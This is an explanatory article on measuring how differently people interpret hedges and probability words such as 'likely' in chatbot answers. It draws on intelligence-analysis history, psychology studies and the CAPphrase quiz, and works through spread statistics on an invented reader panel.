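# Measuring how differently people read the same AI answer

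## What it means for readers to differ over one answer

People who read the same statement about something uncertain often infer different probabilities from it. Psychologists have measured these differences since the 1960s, mostly for words such as "likely" and "possible" in intelligence reports, medical advice and forecasts. The same problem arises with AI chatbots, which answer in ordinary prose, often without numbers.

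Suppose someone with a sore back asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen would help, and it replies, "I think a few days of ibuprofen will likely ease the pain. There is a small risk of stomach bleeding." Three people read this reply. Ruth takes the first sentence to mean a 60% chance of relief, Daniel 75% and Owen 90%. Ruth takes the risk of bleeding to be about 5%, Daniel 1% and Owen 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how readers can differ without misunderstanding a word, and it would be hard to say that any of the three is wrong. Their readings could still lead them to act differently, since Ruth might decide not to take ibuprofen and Owen might take it.

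Each of these numbers is a *reading*, which is what one reader takes an answer to mean. Researchers usually record it as a probability from 0 to 100%. *Reader spread* is how much readings of the same text differ between people. Here, the spread for the chance of relief is 30 percentage points, measured simply as the highest reading minus the lowest.

### Hedges, probability words and risk statements

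"Likely" is a *probability word*, a word or phrase that states a chance without a number. "I think", "might" and "as far as I recall" are *hedges*, wording that weakens a claim. The sentence about bleeding is a *risk statement*, which gives the chance of a harmful outcome. The categories partly overlap, since "might" weakens a claim and also hints at a chance, but they pose different problems for a reader.

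A hedge often leaves it unclear what the doubt is about. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review of the research, separates direct uncertainty about a fact or number from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the knowledge behind it. Its example is a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The one-half chance of heads is direct uncertainty. A suspicion that the coin came from a trickster is indirect uncertainty, because it casts doubt on the whole basis for the one half, and it is hard to express as a number. "Likely" expresses direct uncertainty, while "I think" may express the indirect kind or may just be polite. On reading "I think", one reader will lower their estimate of the chance of relief, another will keep the number but trust it less, and a third will skip over the phrase.

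Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, met the same puzzle in intelligence reports. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* assigned roughly 75% to both "likely" and "we believe". A reader who counted both in "we believe it likely" would have to multiply them, and 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56, barely better than even. Kent thought this ridiculous. He observed that writers add "we believe" out of modesty and almost never mean to change the odds, so he would have ruled that only "likely" expresses them. That rule settles the matter for writers who know it, but a reader who has never heard of it may still multiply the two figures or make some rough adjustment of that kind.

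Most harms in health advice are uncommon, so two readings of a risk can be only a few percentage points apart and still describe very different dangers. Ruth and Owen differ by 30 points on relief and by only about 5 points on bleeding, but Ruth's reading of the bleeding risk as 5% is fifty times Owen's reading of one in a thousand.

A reading also leaves out whether the person took the answer as encouragement or as a warning, so two people can agree on the number and still differ. Teigen, a psychologist who has worked on these expressions since the 1980s, objects to treating words as an imperfect substitute for numbers. "It is possible that the pain will ease" encourages the reader, and "it is not certain that the pain will ease" warns, even when both readers would write down 50%.

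### What reader spread does not include

Ruth, Daniel and Owen read identical text. If each had asked the chatbot separately, they might have received three different replies, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Daniel's reply might have had "probably" where Ruth's had "may", and comparing their readings would then have mixed up variation in the model with variation among its readers. A study of readers therefore gives different people the same text. Asking the model the same question repeatedly measures its consistency instead, and even a chatbot that gave exactly the same reply every time could have readers whose interpretations differed by 30 points.

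*Reading bias* is the gap between the average reading and the *intended meaning*, the probability or range the writer meant to convey. Suppose the developer had instructed the chatbot to write "likely" only for a 75% chance. The three readings of 60, 75 and 90% average 75%, so they are spread out but have no bias. If all three readers had taken "likely" to mean 60%, the bias would be 15 points and the spread would be zero.

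Real readers tend to show both bias and spread. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report. The panel reserves "very unlikely" for chances below 10%, but the median reader who saw no numbers in the sentence put it at 33%, a bias towards the middle of the scale. The readings also varied widely from person to person. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in their review *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, report the same bias towards the middle from an experiment with pairs of people. One member of each pair saw a spinner and described its chances in words, and the other had to bid for a gamble based on that description. The bidders generally interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the describers had meant them.

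An AI answer often has no intended meaning to compare readings with. If nobody has tied the chatbot's "likely" to a number, for example, its reading bias is undefined. Researchers can still measure reader spread, which is a large part of the measure's appeal for AI answers.

Readers may also disagree with what they think an answer says. Ruth may have tried ibuprofen last winter without success, so she could take the reply to mean a 60% chance of relief but believe the chance is 30%. Her answer to "How likely is it that the tablets will help?" would give her belief, while her answer to "What chance of relief does the reply give?" would give her reading. Budescu and his co-authors first measured each volunteer's attitudes to the environment and climate change, then asked what probability the report's authors intended. They found no consistent link between attitudes and readings.

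Readers' beliefs about an event can change the number they attach to a word such as "probable". In research that Budescu and Wallsten review, people's knowledge of the weather led them to give the word a higher number when it described snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. Budescu and Wallsten also describe a study by Ruth Beyth-Marom in which political forecasters translated phrases into numbers twice, once in isolation and once inside paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. The forecasters disagreed more about most of the phrases when they read them in the paragraphs. One of Beyth-Marom's explanations was that they had mixed their own judgement of the events with their interpretation of the words.

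Another of her explanations was that the paragraphs contained other vague terms. The ibuprofen reply contains one, "ease the pain". If Ruth counts only complete relief and Owen counts any improvement, they could interpret "likely" the same way and still give different numbers. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the chance of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, where readers may differ over what is large and what is abrupt. Unless the question defines the event precisely, reader spread will include disagreement about what the event is, which should not be attributed to the probability word.

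Finally, readers may agree on what the answer means but disagree about whether it is any good. Daniel may find the reply helpful, while someone else who also reads 75% thinks a chatbot should have asked about stomach ulcers first. Conversely, Ruth and Owen could both rate the reply five out of five even though their readings are at opposite ends of the spread.

A text can serve its readers well even when they read it differently. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment by Ido Erev and others with groups of seven. One member, the forecaster, saw a spinner divided into three sectors and told the group the chances, in words or in numbers. Three of the others then bet. In groups that earned most when the bets differed, forecasters used words more and more over the trials, while in groups that earned most when the bets agreed, their use of words stayed level. The forecasters in the first kind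 of group seem to have noticed that vague language scatters people's choices, and to have used it for that purpose. This is a special case, since patients deciding about ibuprofen gain nothing from having their choices scattered.

### The same reader on another day

Ruth put the chance of relief at 60%, but she may put it at 70% if she reads the reply again next week. *Within-reader variation* is how much one person's readings of the same text differ from one occasion to another. If each reader is asked only once, researchers cannot distinguish this variation from real differences between people. Ruth may have said 60% and Daniel 75% because they consistently interpret the reply differently, or because their answers vary from day to day even though their interpretations are much the same.

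The evidence suggests that each person interprets a given term consistently. Budescu and Wallsten cite studies of army personnel, of psychology students and faculty, and of children aged 9 to 15, all of which found far more variation between people than within them. Each climate volunteer also gave stable numbers for a given term from sentence to sentence, although the sentences described different events. People seem less consistent when choosing words than when reading them. When 20 people described each of 11 spinners six times, the probabilities to which they applied a word varied more within one person than between people in about half the cases.

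A reader's interpretation of a word can also be vague but consistent. Ruth may think "likely" covers anything from 55% to 80%, yet pick 60% every time someone asks her for a single figure. Budescu and Wallsten treat that range as part of what the word means to her, so it would be wrong to count it as error.

### Kent's essay and the NATO officers

Much of the subject's early history comes from intelligence work. In a March 1951 estimate, Kent's office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

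Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had worked on the wording and approved it. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. He found this more disturbing than the misunderstanding with the State Department, and with reason. The sentence had no single intended meaning for the chairman to misread, because the Board members had agreed on its wording without realising that they disagreed about the probability.

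Kent's essay appeared with a companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which collected replies from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer. By that fairly generous test, they agreed on the meaning of "probably" and "likely" but not of "possibly", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers, who used such reports, consistently gave lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them. Wark also warned that respondents' knowledge of the countries in his test sentences might have affected their replies, another case in which readers' own beliefs may influence their interpretation.

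The best-known demonstration is a later experiment by NATO intelligence analysts, described in *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown, Kelly and colleagues, 1977), a manual written for the US Department of Defense. The analysts gave 23 officers, from squadron leader to lieutenant general, sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", changing only the qualifying words. The officers wrote down the probability they would take from each sentence. Their answers were close together for "better than even" and widely scattered for most of the other phrases. They already knew a scale of Kent's that tied such phrases to numbers, but plainly did not use it. The handbook credits the survey to the NATO analysts, though others often credit Kent, as *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018) does.

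### The illusion of communication

The handbook also describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire was holding but "could be broken within a week". He meant a 30% chance, but a colleague who had helped him prepare the statement thought it meant 80%. Both thought they agreed until someone asked for numbers.

By 1985, Budescu and Wallsten were calling this the *illusion of communication*: people assume that others understand a probability word as they do. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) restate the idea in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and argue that failing to appreciate how much interpretations vary is what ultimately undermines communication. A reader who knew that "likely" might mean 60% or 90% could ask which, or allow for both, but Owen, who is sure that it means 90%, has no reason to ask. Kent learned of the misunderstanding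 over Yugoslavia only because the chairman happened to raise it.

In *Verbal Probabilities: Ambiguous, Context-Dependent, or Both?* (1988), Wibecke Brun and Karl Halvor Teigen measured how far people misjudge one another's interpretations. They asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained fewer than 65% of the numbers that individual doctors had actually given. Auditors did worse in a 1994 study by Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson, where their 90% ranges contained 56% of interpretations across 23 phrases.

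Doctors should be a fairly easy case because they share a training and a professional vocabulary, and Brun and Teigen found more agreement among physicians than among parents of young children. But people tend to make their 90% ranges too narrow for all sorts of unknown quantities. Some of the shortfall may therefore be general overconfidence rather than anything specific to language, and we can't separate the two from the percentages alone.

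The illusion that everyone shares the same meaning is not complete. Budescu and Wallsten describe a survey of 442 students in which 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. They suggest that people prefer to receive numbers because they know how much individuals differ in the phrases they choose. People probably know in a general way that such phrases are loose, but still treat their own number as the natural one when they read a particular "likely". Brun and Teigen's doctors behaved much like this. They gave ranges, so they expected some disagreement, but they expected too little of it.

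## Asking readers what they understood

To find out what Ruth, Daniel and Owen took "will likely ease the pain" to mean, a researcher has to set them a task, and their answers depend partly on the task. They could give a single number, give a range with a best guess inside it, rate how well various probabilities fit "likely", choose between "likely" and another phrase, or make a decision based on the reply.

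### A single number

In the simplest task, the reader sees a sentence and gives a percentage. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the claim was from the speaker's point of view. People answered on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Each person saw 14 expressions twice, with a new speaker and claim each time.

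Steps of 5 percentage points are fine enough to record how people read "likely" but far too coarse for most harms. Ruth could record her 5% chance of stomach bleeding, but Daniel (1%) and Owen (0.1%) would probably both pick 0, which would hide the tenfold difference between them. A box that accepts any number solves this only for people who bother to enter decimals.

A single number also doesn't show how wide a range the phrase covers for the reader, and some people may choose the middle of the scale because they are unsure. When 21 people rated their confidence in 600 factual statements, once in words and once in numbers, they used 0.5 more often than the equivalent phrase, "toss-up". Budescu and Wallsten suggest that people with a vague opinion may choose 0.5 because they can defend it whatever the truth is. A reader who has no idea what chance "possible" conveys might write 50% for the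 same reason, and the researcher couldn't tell this from a considered 50%.

The rest of the questionnaire also affects people's answers. In a study by Hamm that Budescu and Wallsten review, people disagreed less about 19 phrases when the phrases were listed in order than when they were listed randomly. In an ordered list, people can tell roughly where each phrase belongs from the phrases next to it, so some of the agreement comes from the layout.

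### A lowest, best and highest value

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 volunteers to read sentences from a US intelligence report and give the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's authors intended by each. If asked the same about "likely" in the ibuprofen reply, Ruth might answer 55, 60 and 80%.

Such ranges are often wide. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, the median range spanned about 10 points for "almost impossible" and "almost certain" but more than 50 points for "possible". Researchers have to require a range, because few people give one when they can give a single number.

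The main weakness of the task is that readers decide for themselves how well a word must fit a probability before they include it. One person includes every probability that "likely" could describe, while another includes only those it describes well, so they may report different ranges even if they understand the word identically.

The task also confuses some people. Bocklisch (2019), in *Different or the Same?*, asked German participants, most of them students, for the typical, minimum and maximum number of cases in 100 that words such as "frequently" describe. Bocklisch excluded 13 of the 146 participants because they did not understand the task. Wintle and colleagues received some answers in an impossible order, such as a lowest value above the best estimate, and sorted them. This changed 184 lowest values, 116 best estimates and 137 highest values. Sorting is sensible if someone filled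 in the boxes the wrong way round, but it also makes three random numbers look like a valid range.

### A membership function

A membership function gives every probability from 0 to 1 a score for how well it fits the phrase. A score of 1 means the probability is an ideal example of what the phrase means to this reader, and 0 means the phrase does not cover it. The scores need not add up to 1, because they describe what the phrase means, not how likely different outcomes are.

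Researchers can build a simple, triangular version from the three numbers above. Call the lowest value *a*, the best value *b* and the highest value *c*. The curve is at 0 up to *a*, rises in a straight line to 1 at *b*, falls in a straight line to 0 at *c* and stays there. For a probability *p*, the score is therefore:

- (*p* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) when *p* is between *a* and *b*
- (*c* − *p*) / (*c* − *b*) when *p* is between *b* and *c*
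- 0 everywhere else

With Ruth's 55, 60 and 80, a probability of 57% scores (57 − 55) / (60 − 55) = 0.4, and 70% scores (80 − 70) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. Because her triangle leans to the right, the average of all the probabilities, weighted by score, is (55 + 60 + 80) / 3 = 65%, 5 points above her best value. The triangle also partly solves the problem of readers setting their own standards. If Ruth had listed only the probabilities that scored 0.5 or more, her range would have been 57.5 to 70% instead of 55 to 80%.

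The straight sides are an assumption, since Ruth hasn't said how well 70% fits. Thomas Wallsten, Budescu and others originally obtained such curves by showing people a phrase and two spinners with different chances, then asking which spinner the phrase described better and by how much. From many such comparisons, they could work out a whole curve for each person. The curves predicted which of two phrases the same people would say better described a single spinner. Later work found that direct ratings give nearly the same curves in much less time.

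People's curves differ in shape as well as position. For "unlikely", 67% of the curves in one study had a single peak, and 25% fell as the probability rose. A triangle can approximate a falling curve if the reader gives 0 as both the lowest and the best value, but it can't represent a reader for whom every number from 5 to 15% fits the word perfectly.

Wintle and colleagues read each volunteer's triangle at 5-point intervals and averaged the scores, as a step towards a lexicon based on how people use the words. An averaged curve is harder to interpret than an individual one. If "likely" meant almost exactly 60% to Ruth and almost exactly 90% to Owen, their average would spread across the scale and make the word look vague, although it is precise to both of them. Budescu and Wallsten similarly object that curves drawn from pooled answers reflect differences between people, not how vague a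 word is to each person.

### A choice between two phrases

Researchers can also study how people read a phrase without asking for numbers. They show readers "likely" and "probable" and ask which conveys the higher probability. This avoids rounding and any unease about percentages. It also tests whether people agree about the words and merely use the percentage scale differently. In a 1985 study, Budescu and Wallsten asked people to rank phrases and found that different people ranked them in different orders, which differences in how people use percentages can't explain.

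A choice shows which phrase a reader considers higher, but not by how much. A reader who considers the two equal still has to choose, and may just pick whichever comes first. Response times give some indication of the gap, because people take longer to compare phrases that are closer in meaning.

Bocklisch checked how well comparisons agree with numbers by having participants rate how similar pairs of frequency words were, then comparing these ratings with how far the words' membership functions overlapped. The correlation was 0.72, so the two methods broadly agreed. They may have differed partly because each word in a pair becomes a reference point for the other, which does not happen when people judge a word alone.

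A more practical drawback of using the task for AI answers is that two complete replies usually differ in more than one phrase, so a reader's choice between them won't show which difference mattered.

### An action taken on the text

A researcher can also observe how people use a text instead of asking them about it. Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019), in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, showed readers three colours and a short description, then had them pick the colour it described. The description worked if they picked the colour its writer had in mind. "Blue" is an accurate description of dark blue, but it fails when one of the other colours is light blue. This scoring requires an intended meaning, which many AI answers lack.

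The neatest way to find out what probability a reader takes a phrase to mean is to use gambles. In an experiment by Wallsten, Budescu and Erev, people chose between two gambles with the same prize. A spinner showed the chance of winning one, and a phrase described the chance of winning the other. Since the prizes were equal, it made sense to choose whichever gamble seemed more likely to win. The researchers varied the chance shown on the spinner and repeated each choice nine times. If Owen preferred a gamble described as "likely" to a spinner at 85%, but preferred a spinner at 95% to that gamble, he would be reading "likely" as a probability between 85% and 95%.

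Most actions are harder to interpret, because two readers who act differently may have understood the same probability. How much someone bids for a gamble depends on the prize and on their taste for risk. Whether Ruth takes ibuprofen depends on how much her back hurts and how much she fears bleeding. Even the tone of a phrase can change a decision. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same numbers. *What's the chance of that?*, a University of Tokyo press release from November 2026, also reported that positive or negative wording can influence decisions.

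### Whose probability the question asks for

Any question about a text has to make clear whose probability readers should give, since Ruth's own belief about ibuprofen may differ from her reading of the reply. Belem and colleagues separated the two by naming a speaker and asking for that speaker's probability. Wintle and colleagues asked, "What do you think the authors mean by 'likely'?"

Later in the same survey, Wintle and colleagues asked what each phrase meant "to you", without putting it in a sentence. This third kind of question measures how readers would use the phrase themselves, which can differ from how they interpret it when someone else writes it. Budescu and Wallsten report that people's membership functions were broader and closer to 50% for phrases chosen by others than for phrases they had chosen themselves.

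The averages in Wintle's survey fit this pattern. "Unlikely" averaged 29% when the question was about the authors and 22% when it was about the reader, and "likely" averaged 73% and 75%. But the questions about the authors also came with sentences from intelligence reports, and three of the four groups could look up official ranges while answering them, so the 7-point gap for "unlikely" may have causes other than the question's wording.

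Even when a question is clear, people's own beliefs can influence their answers without their noticing. Belem and colleagues therefore built their main test from claims that readers could not check. Participants didn't know Maria's boss, so they had little opinion of their own about the boss's pets to confuse with Maria's. By contrast, someone who reads "Maria believes it is unlikely that the capital of Peru is Lima" has to set aside a fact to report what Maria thinks.

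To test how much knowing the facts matters, Belem and colleagues repeated the task with true and false trivia. They scored each answer by the share of answers in the first experiment that matched it exactly. The average score was 17.6% for claims people couldn't check and 16.7% for trivia, so knowing the facts made little difference, at least when the question was so plainly about the speaker.

Claims that readers can't check reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, since everyone has some idea how common it is to own two pets. They are also unlike most of what people ask chatbots about. A practical compromise would be to test a phrase first in such claims and then in realistic answers, and see how much readers' interpretations change.

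### The CAPphrase quiz

Adam Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), short for Comparative and Absolute Probability phrase dataset, combines two of these tasks on an unusually large scale. Kucharski, an epidemiologist, had seen many polls on probability words, but the largest open dataset he could find covered just over a hundred people. His online quiz had 5,174 respondents, according to a later analysis, *probability phrases*. They first chose the phrase that conveyed the higher probability in each of ten pairs, then gave a number from 0 to 100% for each of 19 phrases in random order. At 29 answers each, the total is 150,046 judgements, which matches Kucharski's figure of over 150,000.

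"Realistic possibility" had the highest variance, a measure of how widely the numbers scatter around their average. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British officials define the phrase as a 40 to 50% chance, and that it often appears in headlines. The people writing the official assessments may have only that ten-point range in mind, but most headline readers haven't seen the definition.

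Participants could enter any whole number, but more than half of their estimates were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5. One person in five rounded every estimate. Rounding can hide or exaggerate a difference between readers. Two people who have 73% and 77% in mind may both write 75%, while two others who have 74% and 76% in mind may write 70% and 80%. These errors hardly matter for a phrase whose estimates span 40 points, but they matter when a researcher compares two phrases with similar estimates.

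In the comparisons, nobody thought "almost no chance" conveyed a higher probability than "will happen". "Could happen" and "might happen" split people almost evenly. This may be because half the participants firmly believe "could" is higher and half believe "might" is, or because they all see no difference and are guessing.

Everyone who took the quiz saw one of their pairs twice, at the start and the end of the comparisons, with the two phrases in reverse order the second time. In *A divided crowd doesn't mean most people change their answers*, Ponce (2026) looked at 18 pairs for which the majority choice got only 50 to 70% of first answers. Of the 612 people who saw one of these pairs twice, 12.3% changed their answer, whereas two different people would have disagreed 46.5% of the time. If everyone had been guessing, about half would have changed their answer, so most people evidently had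 a view. They may also have remembered their first answer, since only a few questions separated it from the second.

Kucharski also checked each person's choices against their numbers. Someone who picks "probable" as a higher chance than "likely", then gives "probable" 70% and "likely" 75%, has contradicted themselves. This needn't mean much when the phrases are so similar, since a person who sees hardly any difference could easily lean one way in the first task and the other way in the second. A contradiction between "unlikely" and "very likely" would be more significant. Rounding complicates the check because a person who gives both phrases 70% has neither confirmed nor contradicted their choice.

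One thing the quiz can't show is how much people's numbers vary from one occasion to another, as nobody rated the same phrase twice.

Its sample is also self-selected, so although five thousand participants make the averages very stable, they don't make the sample representative. People came across the quiz online and took it because it interested them. Some found it through posts such as FlowingData's *your interpretation of uncertainty language compared* (2026), on a site for people who like charts and statistics. Such people are probably more at ease with percentages than most, which may have made their answers more alike, since Wintle and colleagues found a modest link between skill with numbers and agreement with official ranges. The quiz collected no device identifiers or internet addresses, so it would be hard to spot anyone who took it twice.

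Differences between the groups who took part were small. Americans gave estimates about 3% higher than British participants, and Kucharski doubts that the gap matters in practice. Such a small difference suggests that the mix of nationalities had little effect on the results, though it isn't evidence about people who would never take such a quiz.

### Carelessness and real differences

Some of the spread in any dataset comes from people who misread the question or didn't try. But removing the strangest answers can also remove real disagreement, which is what the researcher wants to measure. If a reader really thinks "a small risk" means one in a thousand, deleting that answer would make readers look more alike than they are.

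Kucharski removed only answers that were more than four standard deviations from a phrase's average (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). This rule removes answers from people who misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", because most answers to that phrase are close together. It doesn't remove answers to phrases like "might happen", which vary more. If a phrase averages 50% with a standard deviation of 13 points, for example, the limits are -2% and 102%, so the rule can't remove anything. It therefore keeps random answers along with real disagreement.

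A better way to identify careless people is to use check items, which are questions that all attentive readers would answer the same way, such as whether "will happen" is more probable than "almost no chance". If the quiz drew its pairs evenly, about 270 people saw that question. If one participant in twenty had been clicking at random, we would expect about seven wrong answers, but there were none. Random clicking must have been rare, at least in the first part of the quiz. The question of whom to filter out also arises with the dataset of AI hedges discussed in a later section.

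A reader can pass every check and still answer inconsistently, so researchers repeat items to separate variation in one reader's answers from lasting differences between readers. The repeated item must use the same text. Belem and colleagues showed each person each expression twice, but in different sentences, so a changed answer could reflect the new sentence.

The time between the two occasions also matters. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology for studies that measured whether annotators, the people who label texts, agreed with themselves, and found 56. Most of these either had people repeat the items within the same session or did not clearly report the gap. In the two studies that compared different gaps, people became less consistent as the gap grew.

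Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 16 people labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included judging whether a message was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. People gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, while two different people agreed in 66.7% of cases. The gap is only 7.5 percentage points, so surprisingly little of the disagreement between people can come from lasting differences between them.

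This looks very different from the quiz, where people changed their answers about a quarter as often as two strangers disagreed. The two-week gap probably explains part of the difference. The researchers also deliberately picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and participants chose labels, not probabilities. The older studies of probability words, which found much more variation between people than within each person's answers, are a closer guide to how people read "likely". But their findings may not hold for a whole AI answer with several hedges, which may be more like the texts in this experiment.

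People can also be inconsistent without being careless. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would help separate ambiguous texts from ones on which people hold different views, because people should waver over an ambiguous text but stick to their opinion of an offensive one. They asked two researchers to classify the texts as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, and found no significant link between these categories and how often people agreed with themselves or with each other. The two researchers often disagreed about the categories, so the test was weak, but the idea remains unproven.

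*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a single expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes, labelled each one, and repeated the work up to ten months later. The expert put the divisions in much the same places but often changed the labels. Agreement between the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason, and many of the changes followed a pattern, with the same label starting one step earlier or later in the story. A study of one person reading ancient myths can't show how often this happens, but a researcher who treated every changed answer as careless would have discarded this expert's work.

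## Calculating how far readers differ

The 30-point spread between Ruth, Daniel and Owen was the highest reading minus the lowest. This range is easy to understand, but it depends only on the two most extreme readers, and it grows as more people take part. If readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average range is about 35 points for five readers and about 75 points for a hundred. A larger study would therefore seem to find more disagreement even if its readers differed no more than those in a smaller one.

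Other statistics avoid this problem, and a small invented panel shows how they work. Four readers, A to D, each see three chatbot replies about tomorrow's weather. The replies are identical except that one calls rain unlikely, one possible and one likely. For each reply, the readers give the percentage chance of rain they think it conveys.

| Reader | "Unlikely" | "Possible" | "Likely" | Reader's average |
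|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 65 | 28.3 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 70 | 38.3 |
| C | 25 | 50 | 70 | 48.3 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 75 | 51.7 |
| Phrase average | 20 | 35 | 70 | 41.7 |

### The distance between readings

The standard deviation measures how far readings typically lie from their average. The four readings for "possible" average 35: one is 25 below that, one is 5 below, and two are 15 above. The squares of these distances are 625, 25, 225 and 225, which add up to 1,100. Dividing by three, one less than the number of readers, gives a variance of 366.7, and the square root of that is 19.1 points. Dividing by four would make the spread slightly too small on average, because the readings lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The same steps give 9.1 points for "unlikely" and 4.1 for "likely". The panel disagrees about "possible" roughly twice as much as about "unlikely", and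 hardly disagrees about "likely".

Squaring gives extreme readers a lot of influence, and reader A alone contributes 625 of the 1,100 for "possible". The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the readings, is less sensitive to extremes. With four readers, it can be calculated by subtracting the midpoint of the lower two readings from the midpoint of the upper two. For "possible" these midpoints are 20 and 50, so the interquartile range is 30 points, compared with 15 for "unlikely" and 5 for "likely". Many spreadsheets use a different rule and would give 25, 12.5 and 2.5. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of readers, but a small study should state its rule. The interquartile range also misses some disagreement. In a group of 100, the 20 lowest readers could all drop to 0% without changing it.

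The mean difference between pairs is perhaps the easiest measure to explain to someone who has never studied statistics. It is how far apart two readers on the panel are, on average. Four readers make six pairs, and for "possible" the pairs differ by 20, 40, 40, 20, 20 and 0 points, an average of 23.3. The averages for "unlikely" and "likely" are 11.7 and 5.

This measure is closely related to the standard deviation. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), which describes software for measuring agreement, uses the identity that the variance is exactly half the average squared difference between pairs. For "possible", the squared differences average 733.3, and half of that is 366.7, the same variance as before.

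None of these statistics measures how vague a word is to a single reader, so Budescu and Wallsten propose using the variance of that reader's membership function. The variance is the average squared distance of each probability from the function's average, with each probability weighted by how well it fits the word. For the triangle produced by Ruth's answers of 55, 60 and 80%, the square root of the variance is about 5.4 points. This describes how loosely Ruth uses "likely", and adding more readers would not change it.

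### Readers in two camps

The panel may be split into two camps on "possible", since A read it as 10% and C and D read it as 50%, but four people are far too few to establish that. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people in larger groups tend to read "possible" as either close to 0 or close to 50%, and that no other common probability word has a wider distribution.

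The statistics above can fail to show a split between two interpretations. Suppose half of a large group reads "possible" as 10% and the other half as 50%. In another large group, equal numbers choose 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. Both groups have an average of 30%, a standard deviation of 20 points and an interquartile range of 40 points. But the first group has two shared interpretations and nobody in it chose 30%, while the second has no shared interpretation. A writer might help the first group by choosing a word with only one of the two meanings.

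A histogram, which shows how many readers gave each answer, reveals the difference immediately. Entropy puts part of it into a single number. If *p* is the share of readers who gave a particular answer, then

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over all the answers anyone gave. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, and it rises as readers divide among more answers. The divided group has an entropy of 1 bit and the scattered group 2.8 bits. A large standard deviation with low entropy is therefore a sign of camps.

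Entropy ignores distance, however, so a group split between 10% and 11% also has an entropy of 1 bit. In the panel, "unlikely" has a higher entropy (2 bits) than "possible" (1.5 bits) only because C and D agree exactly on "possible". Proportional Agreement, the exact-match score that Belem and colleagues used, also ignores distance. Entropy also depends on whether the researcher counts 50% and 51% as different answers, which is awkward when so many people round. A fitted Beta distribution wouldn't reveal the camps either, because its curve can't have two separate peaks inside the scale. Publishing the histogram is better for a word like "possible".

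### Comparing the spread with a maximum

A standard deviation of 19 points means little to someone who doesn't know how large it could have been. Several indices therefore compare the observed variance with a reference value. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, reviews eight measures of agreement, including *r*_wg, the most widely used index of this type:

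*r*_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ reference variance)

A value of 1 means that everyone gave the same number. The meaning of lower values depends on the reference variance. One common choice is the variance we'd expect if people picked answers at random, with every answer equally likely. For whole numbers from 0 to 100 this is 850, so "possible" scores 1 − 366.7/850 = 0.57. Another is the largest possible variance, 2,500, which occurs when half the readers say 0 and half say 100. Using it raises the score for the same four readings of "possible" to 0.85.

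With the random reference, the index falls below 0 when readers disagree more than random answers would. Some researchers reset negative values to 0, but O'Neill points out that this discards information, because negative values suggest that people cluster near opposite ends of the scale. A group split into two clusters that are closer together can still score above 0. For example, the group divided between 10 and 50% has a variance of only 400, so it scores 0.53.

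The usual formula also divides by one less than the number of readers to get the observed variance, but uses a reference variance that assumes a whole population. If two of the panel had said 0 and the other two 100, the observed variance would have been 3,333, and an index designed to reach 0 at maximum disagreement would have been −0.33. The mismatch matters much less with a hundred readers.

A further difficulty is that readings near the ends of the scale have less room to vary. If the average reading is 5%, the variance can't exceed 5 × 95 = 475 in a large group. An index called *a*_wg adjusts for this by using the largest variance possible for the observed average. On a scale from 0 to 100, with average *M* and *k* readers, that maximum is (100*M* − *M*²) × *k*/(*k* − 1), and

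*a*_wg = 1 − (2 × observed variance ÷ maximum variance for that average)

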